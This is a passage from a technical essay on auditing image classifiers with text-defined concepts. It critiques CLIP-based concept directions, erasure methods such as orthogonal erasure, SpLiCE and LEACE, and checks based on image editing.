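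But she would have to ask it about horns in every picture. Shi and colleagues asked only about concepts on a list for the image's own class and counted all others as absent. In a sample of off-list concepts to which the model responded strongly, the same check found that 72.9% were visible. These labels also reveal the class, because the choice of list depends on the right answer. When the researchers deleted the off-list concepts at test time, ImageNet accuracy rose from 81.9% to 86.5%. After they changed the training to ignore off-list concepts instead of counting them as absent, the same deletion lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 80.9%.

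Detectors, like CLIP, also have trouble with relations between objects. Shi and colleagues built 236 pairs of phrases such as "dog jumping to catch a frisbee" and "dog resting beside a frisbee". OWLv2 picked the correct phrase 53.8% of the time, barely better than guessing, compared with 82.6% for GPT-4o. This may not matter for a concept like "horns", but a detector would be a poor replacement for human labels for "a goat butting another goat".

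### What human labels cost

Human labels avoid all these models, but they limit which concepts an auditor can test. RIVAL10 has 28 attributes. Broden began with 1,197 concepts, and the 468 left after filtering had an average of 38 pictures each, too few to measure accuracy precisely on any single concept. With text-defined concepts, an auditor can test 20,000 words in an afternoon. It makes sense to search with text and label pictures only for the few concepts on which the audit's conclusion depends.

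Even if people label every picture correctly, the learned direction can be wrong because the pictures with the concept can have different backgrounds from those without it. Suppose the auditor uses ordinary pictures of horned animals, 80% of them on grass, and random pictures without horns, 20% of them on grass. The simplest way to get a direction is to subtract the average features of the pictures without horns from those of the pictures with horns. If grass and horns are each 1 when present and 0 when absent, this gives $(0.6, 1)$, with grass first. A head that uses only grass has a sensitivity of 0.51 to this direction after it is scaled to length one.

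This direction has a cosine of 0.97 with the faulty text-defined direction from example A, $(0.5, 0.5)$. She would take the agreement as independent confirmation, even though both directions mix grass with horns. If the labelled pictures balanced grass and horns, the human-labelled direction would be $(0, 1)$ and the cosine would drop to 0.71.

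## Testing whether the concept changes the vision model's output

An auditor can test whether the concept "horns" affects the ibex prediction by changing the concept and observing the output. She can shift the features along the concept direction, erase the concept from the features, or edit the horns out of the photograph.

There is a good argument that a change in the output shows she tested the vision model's concept rather than CLIP's. CLIP plays no part in the vision model's predictions. If the ibex logit falls when she removes something from the features, the vision model's head must have been using it, and a mistake in CLIP can't create that dependence.

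The effect is real, but it may be attributed to the wrong concept. CLIP and the aligner choose the direction in which the user changes the features, and the head has no access to the word the user typed. In example A, a head that used only grass was sensitive to "horns" because half of the "horns" direction was grass. Nearly any edit will change the logits somewhat, because almost no direction in a 512-dimensional space is exactly perpendicular to the head's weights.

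### Sensitivity with a linear head

When the head is a single linear layer on the final features, the logit for class $k$ is $w_k \cdot f(x)$ plus a constant, where $w_k$ holds the head's weights for that class. Write $d = Wt$ for the concept direction. The sensitivity is then

$$S_k = \frac{w_k \cdot d}{\|d\|} .$$

This formula doesn't depend on the image, so there is one sensitivity for each pair of class and concept. The ResNet-18 that Hu and colleagues studied has a head with 512 inputs and 10 outputs. It would have 180 sensitivities to the 18 attributes they used, and an auditor with the aligner could compute them all without running the network on any images.

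The sensitivity for a single class can mislead, however. Adding the same vector to every class's weights changes all the logits for an image equally, so the predictions stay the same, but every class's sensitivity to "horns" shifts by the same amount and may change sign. Comparing two classes is safer because the shift doesn't affect the difference between their sensitivities. If the sensitivity to "horns" is 0.4 for the ibex class and 0.6 for the sheep class, a push towards "horns" favours sheep over ibex by 0.2 per unit, even though both sensitivities are positive.

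Sensitivity also leaves out how far the features would have to move. Let $s(x)$ be the concept score, taken as a dot product. The smallest edit that brings the score to zero moves the features a distance of $s(x)/\|d\|$ against $d$, and the ibex logit's lead over the sheep logit changes by

$$-\frac{s(x)}{\|d\|} \left( S_{\text{ibex}} - S_{\text{sheep}} \right) .$$

With a linear head, erasing a single concept in this way therefore changes the lead by an amount that depends on the concept score and the sensitivity. If the features have to move 2 units and the difference in sensitivity is 0.4, the lead falls by 0.8. This changes the prediction if the lead was 0.5 but not if it was 2.0.

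In TEXTER, Yamauchi and colleagues use the classifier's head to select the neurons that contribute most to a prediction. They score each neuron by integrated gradients, which multiply its activation by the average gradient of the class logit along a path from zero to the actual features. With a linear head, this score is the activation times the weight. TEXTER synthesises images from the top six neurons, and they ran these images through the classifier to see whether they received the original label. For a vision transformer, only 11% did, but this rose to 99% when they first used an extra trained network to split the features into sparser units.

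This is good evidence that the synthetic images contain what the classifier needs to predict the class. But the words come from the aligner and CLIP, which match each image against a list of descriptions written for the predicted class. In one example, the classifier mistook a water snake for a stick insect, and TEXTER's explanation included "slender antennae". An image built from the neurons behind a "stick insect" prediction will probably match descriptions of stick insects, regardless of what in the photograph activated those neurons.

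### Erasing sets of concepts

Erasing any one concept may leave a prediction unchanged because other concepts compensate. Canizales and colleagues therefore look for two kinds of concept sets. A contrastive explanation is a smallest set whose erasure changes the prediction while all other concepts are kept. An abductive explanation is a smallest set that preserves the prediction when all other concepts are erased. For both, they erase concepts in CLIP's space, map the features back to the vision model's space, and run the vision model's head on them.

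They compare three ways of erasing. Their own, orthogonal erasure, makes the smallest change to the embedding that sets the erased concepts' scores to zero and leaves the other scores as they were. Let $z$ be the image's embedding in CLIP's space, $T$ a matrix with the concept vectors as columns, and $q$ the list of desired scores, with a zero for each erased concept. The new embedding is

$$r = z - T \left( T^{\top} T \right)^{+} \left( T^{\top} z - q \right) .$$

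The requirement to preserve the other scores strongly affects the result. Suppose the vocabulary has two concepts, "horns" and "antlers", whose unit vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.9. An edit that erases only "horns" can't move the embedding along the "horns" vector, because that would also change the "antlers" score. It has to move along "horns" minus 0.9 times "antlers", and be 2.3 times as long as it would be if "antlers" weren't in the vocabulary. The auditor therefore learns what happens when the model loses whatever distinguishes horns from antlers, which may matter little to the ibex class.

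The same requirement can help. In example A, erasing "horns" from an empty meadow lowered the goat logit of the grass-only head from 1 to 0.5. If "grass" is in the vocabulary and CLIP scores it correctly, orthogonal erasure must leave grass unchanged, so the logit stays at 1. An auditor who suspects that a companion of the concept is affecting the result should therefore add that companion to the vocabulary, but leave out near-synonyms.

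SpLiCE, the method of Bhalla and colleagues, writes the embedding as a sum of a few word vectors with positive weights. To erase a concept, it sets that word's weight to zero and adds up the rest. They tried this inside CLIP on celebrity photographs. Removing "glasses" and "eyewear" cut CLIP's accuracy at detecting glasses from 0.88 to 0.69, while its accuracy on gender fell only from 0.97 to 0.96. So the edit was quite selective, though it left some information about glasses in the embedding.

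LEACE needs example images labeled for whether the concept is present. It finds the smallest affine change to the embeddings that removes their covariance with the labels, so no linear classifier can recover the concept. An affine return map preserves this property, so a linear head can't recover the concept either.

To meet its guarantee, LEACE also removes part of any feature that is correlated with the concept in the example images. Suppose grass and horns both have mean zero and variance one, their correlation is 0.8, and the labels measure horns perfectly. LEACE then sets horns to zero and subtracts $0.8 \times \text{horns}$ from grass, because any remaining correlation could be used to predict horns. For an image where both features equal 1, the grass feature drops to 0.2. A head that uses only grass loses most of its logit, and the auditor wrongly concludes that it needed horns. This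 happens even though the labels were perfect and CLIP made no mistake. Example images in which grass and horns are uncorrelated would have prevented the error.

RIVAL10's human labels cover far fewer concepts than the 150 to 300 words in each vocabulary. If the labels for the other words come from CLIP's scores, CLIP's errors affect LEACE too.

### Results on five models

Canizales and colleagues tested five classifiers on RIVAL10 and the satellite image dataset EuroSAT. They retrained only the last layer of each ResNet-18 and VGG19 model.

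| Vision model | Pretrained on | Classifies | Concepts in vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | Captioned web images | RIVAL10 and EuroSAT | 150 |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | RIVAL10 | 300 |
| ResNet-18 | Satellite images | EuroSAT | 300 |
| VGG19 | ImageNet | RIVAL10 | 200 |
| VGG19 | ImageNet | EuroSAT | 200 |

For each model, they picked groups of images with the same outcome, such as correctly classified cars or lakes mistaken for pasture. In each of the four groups in their main results, at least one erasure method needed five or fewer explanations to cover every image, and the next best needed ten or fewer.

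This is weaker evidence than it seems that a few concepts account for the model's behaviour, because two features of the set-up make high coverage easier to reach. The figures include only images for which erasing the entire vocabulary changes the prediction, which leaves out images that the vocabulary fails to explain. There were also many explanations to choose from. For correctly classified cars, the most thorough search with orthogonal erasure found an average of about 1,600 contrastive explanations per image.

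The results also depended heavily on the erasure method. Canizales and colleagues searched for all sets of one or two concepts whose erasure made the ResNet-18 stop recognising a car. They found an average of 3.5 such sets per image with orthogonal erasure, 10 with SpLiCE and 259 with LEACE. With LEACE, erasing "civic" alone was enough for 88% of the images. The most common contrastive explanation from orthogonal erasure needed six concepts and covered only 19%. This is probably because orthogonal erasure preserves related words such as "taxi" and "wagon", while LEACE removes whatever varies with the concept. A finding that the prediction depends on a concept therefore means something different for each method.

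To prove that ten concepts out of 300 suffice as an abductive explanation, one would have to try every combination of the other 290. Canizales and colleagues avoid this by also assuming that the head is monotonic, meaning that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original class. They then need only one check, with all the other concepts erased.

They tested the assumption by restoring up to ten random concepts, one at a time, for the 50 most widely applicable explanations. The prediction stayed the same in 52.5% to 99.1% of checks, depending on the model and the group of images. The lowest rate was for rivers that a ResNet-18 had mistaken for annual crops, where a "sufficient" set of concepts stopped being sufficient in almost half of the checks.

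For contrastive explanations, the corresponding rates were 72.0% to 93.9%. Canizales and colleagues prove that the definition of these explanations doesn't require monotonicity. However, one of their search procedures removes concepts from a set one at a time, and without monotonicity it can miss a smaller set that would also work.

### Odd words through the model's own head

"Fairy" and "coal", the odd explanations for annual crops, came from using CLIP as the classifier, so they aren't evidence about a vision model trained without text. But the explanations for other networks also included strange words for the same class. For the ResNet-18, erasing any one of "tennis", "brown" or "box" was enough to change the prediction for every image analysed. For VGG19, "modest" and "jacket" were common.

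"Brown" and "box" fit a rectangular field seen from above, and "tennis" may stand for flat ground with straight edges. If so, the ResNet-18 could be using sensible features under odd names. The prediction could also be so fragile that erasing almost anything would change it. Only fragility would be a problem the classifier's owner needs to fix, and we can't tell from the words alone which explanation is right.

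Another set of explanations shows more clearly how CLIP's language affects a result about the head. For the ResNet-18's deer class, one explanation combined the presence of "racks" with the absence of "industrial". Canizales and colleagues read this as a sign that the vision model may separate two meanings of "racks", antlers and shelving. A ResNet-18 trained on images has no word for either, so it has nothing to disambiguate. More plausibly, CLIP's vector for "racks" mixes antlers with shelving, and the absence of "industrial" corrects for the shelving. The head's response is real, but the "industrial" half of the explanation reflects the ambiguity of an English word.

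### The round trip

Erasing a concept in CLIP's space also requires mapping the vision model's features into that space and back, which loses any information that CLIP's embedding doesn't record. For example, a vision model may distinguish ibexes from sheep partly by a texture that has no counterpart in CLIP's space. The head then receives features without that texture, so the prediction can change even if the auditor erased nothing.

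SpLiCE loses further information because it rebuilds the embedding from a handful of words. Bhalla and colleagues found that the rebuilt embeddings kept most of CLIP's classification accuracy but were often no closer to the originals than embeddings rebuilt from random vectors. They regard the missing part as non-semantic noise. Losing it may not harm CLIP's own text-based classifier, but another network's head may use it. With VGG19, rebuilding the embedding without erasing anything changed so many predictions that often no usable images remained. Canizales and colleagues dropped SpLiCE for both VGG19 models.

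Orthogonal erasure and LEACE go through the same two maps. The published checks measure how well those maps preserve concept strengths, which they did poorly for VGG19. The checks don't measure how often the maps alone change a prediction, and an auditor needs to know that before attributing a changed prediction to the erased concept.

She can find out by running the round trip without erasing anything. If the prediction changes, she should discard the image or, better, keep the part of the features that the maps lose. Let $m$ map features into CLIP's space, let $r$ map them back, and let $e$ erase the concept. Instead of giving the head $r(e(m(f(x))))$, she can add only the mapped-back change to the original features:

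$$f(x) + r(e(m(f(x)))) - r(m(f(x))) .$$

If the erasure changes nothing, the last two terms cancel and the head gets the original features.

Here is how this might look for one ibex photograph:

| Features given to the head | Ibex logit minus sheep logit |
|---|---|
| Original features | 2.0 |
| Round trip, nothing erased | 0.5 |
| Round trip, "horns" erased | −0.3 |
| Original features plus the mapped-back change | 1.2 |

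The maps cause 1.5 of the drop from 2.0 to −0.3, and the erasure causes only 0.8. With the lost features restored, the model still classifies the photograph as an ibex after the erasure. The standard pipeline measures only the total drop and treats it as evidence that the prediction depends on horns.

Whether 0.8 is a lot depends on what other edits do. The auditor can erase random vectors in CLIP's space, map the changes back, and scale them to the same length as the "horns" edit. Suppose that length is 2 and the difference between the ibex and sheep weights has length 1.5. If the random changes pointed equally in all 512 directions of the feature space, the lead would typically change by

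$$\frac{2 \times 1.5}{\sqrt{512}} = 0.13 ,$$

so 0.8 would be well beyond chance. In practice, the return map favours directions in which images vary a lot, and the head probably uses these too. The random edits may then have a larger effect than the formula predicts, so it's worth running them. Erasing unrelated words is a stricter comparison still.

Comparing against random erasures matters even more when erasing a whole vocabulary. Erasing 300 independent directions from a 512-dimensional space removes, on average, 59% of a random vector's squared length, so many predictions would probably change even if the 300 concepts were meaningless. Canizales and colleagues don't report such a comparison, so we can't tell how much of the effect of erasing a vocabulary depends on its words.

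An auditor can also skip the return map by erasing the concept along $d$ in the vision model's own feature space. This avoids the round trip, but the error in $d$ remains. In example A, the "horns" direction would pass every control in this part, because the grass-only head responds to it much more than to random vectors.

### Editing the picture

An auditor can test the vision model with edited pictures, without using CLIP or an aligner. The auditor removes the horns from a photograph of an ibex with an image editor, runs the original and edited pictures through the unmodified vision model, and compares the logits. If the ibex logit falls and nothing else in the picture has changed, the model uses horns in the ordinary sense of "uses".

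Canizales and colleagues checked some of their contrastive explanations by editing the pictures with the diffusion model Qwen-Image. They removed "sea" and "freight" from pictures of ships, "racks" and "wildlife" from deer, "driver" and "parking" from cars, and "marsh" and "aquarium" from frogs. Erasing these sets of concepts from the features had changed the predictions, but 96% of the edited pictures kept their original class.

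They then ran the edited pictures through the encoders and found that the embeddings still had positive scores for the removed concepts. For example, a ship on dirt or grass still had a positive score for "sea". They conclude that the encoders infer concepts from context even when the pixels showing them are gone, and that the predictions held because the concepts they depended on were still in the embeddings.

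Another explanation, which I find at least as likely, is that the direction called "sea" mostly represents ships. Kazmierczak and colleagues found that CLIP's scores for a part of an object depend far more on the object's class than on whether the part is visible, and a probe trained on such scores would behave the same way. Erasing "sea" from the features would then remove much of the information about the ship and change the prediction. Removing the sea from the picture would leave both the ship and the "sea" score in place.

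Pictures of open water without a ship would help decide between these explanations. If they score high for "sea", the direction responds to sea, and the encoder may represent sea when it detects a ship, even if no sea is visible. If they score low while ships on grass score high, "sea" is the wrong name for the direction. Either way, the edits count against the claim that these predictions need visible sea.

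The edits don't show that the sea has no influence. An unchanged label can hide a large fall in the logit, especially with only ten rather different classes. The auditor should measure the change in the ibex lead, and she can compute the change in the concept score from the same pair of pictures. For an edited picture $x'$ and a linear head, these are

$$(w_{\text{ibex}} - w_{\text{sheep}}) \cdot (f(x') - f(x)) \quad \text{and} \quad d \cdot (f(x') - f(x)) .$$

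If removing the horns lowers both the lead and the score, the text-defined result has support from outside CLIP. If only the lead falls, the model uses horns but the text-defined direction doesn't capture them. If only the score falls, the features encode horns but the head makes little use of that information to tell ibexes from sheep.

An image edit can also test the wrong thing, because it may change more than the concept. Some of the prompts that Canizales and colleagues used told the editor to replace the whole background with white. If the predictions had changed, it would have been unclear whether the missing marsh or the white background was responsible. An unchanged prediction is easier to interpret, since the unwanted changes would have to cancel the effect of the concept. Like CLIP, the editor works from text, so it has to interpret the "racks" of a deer as antlers. Someone needs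 to check the edited images and discard those in which the horns remain or the animal's face has changed.

To measure the effect of editing itself, the auditor can have the editor remove something irrelevant of about the same size, such as a rock beside the animal. She can also add horns to hornless sheep, which should move the logits the other way. Some text-defined results can't be checked by editing because they have no counterpart in pixels. For example, VGG19's most common explanation for annual crops is "modest", which nobody can edit out of a satellite image of a field.
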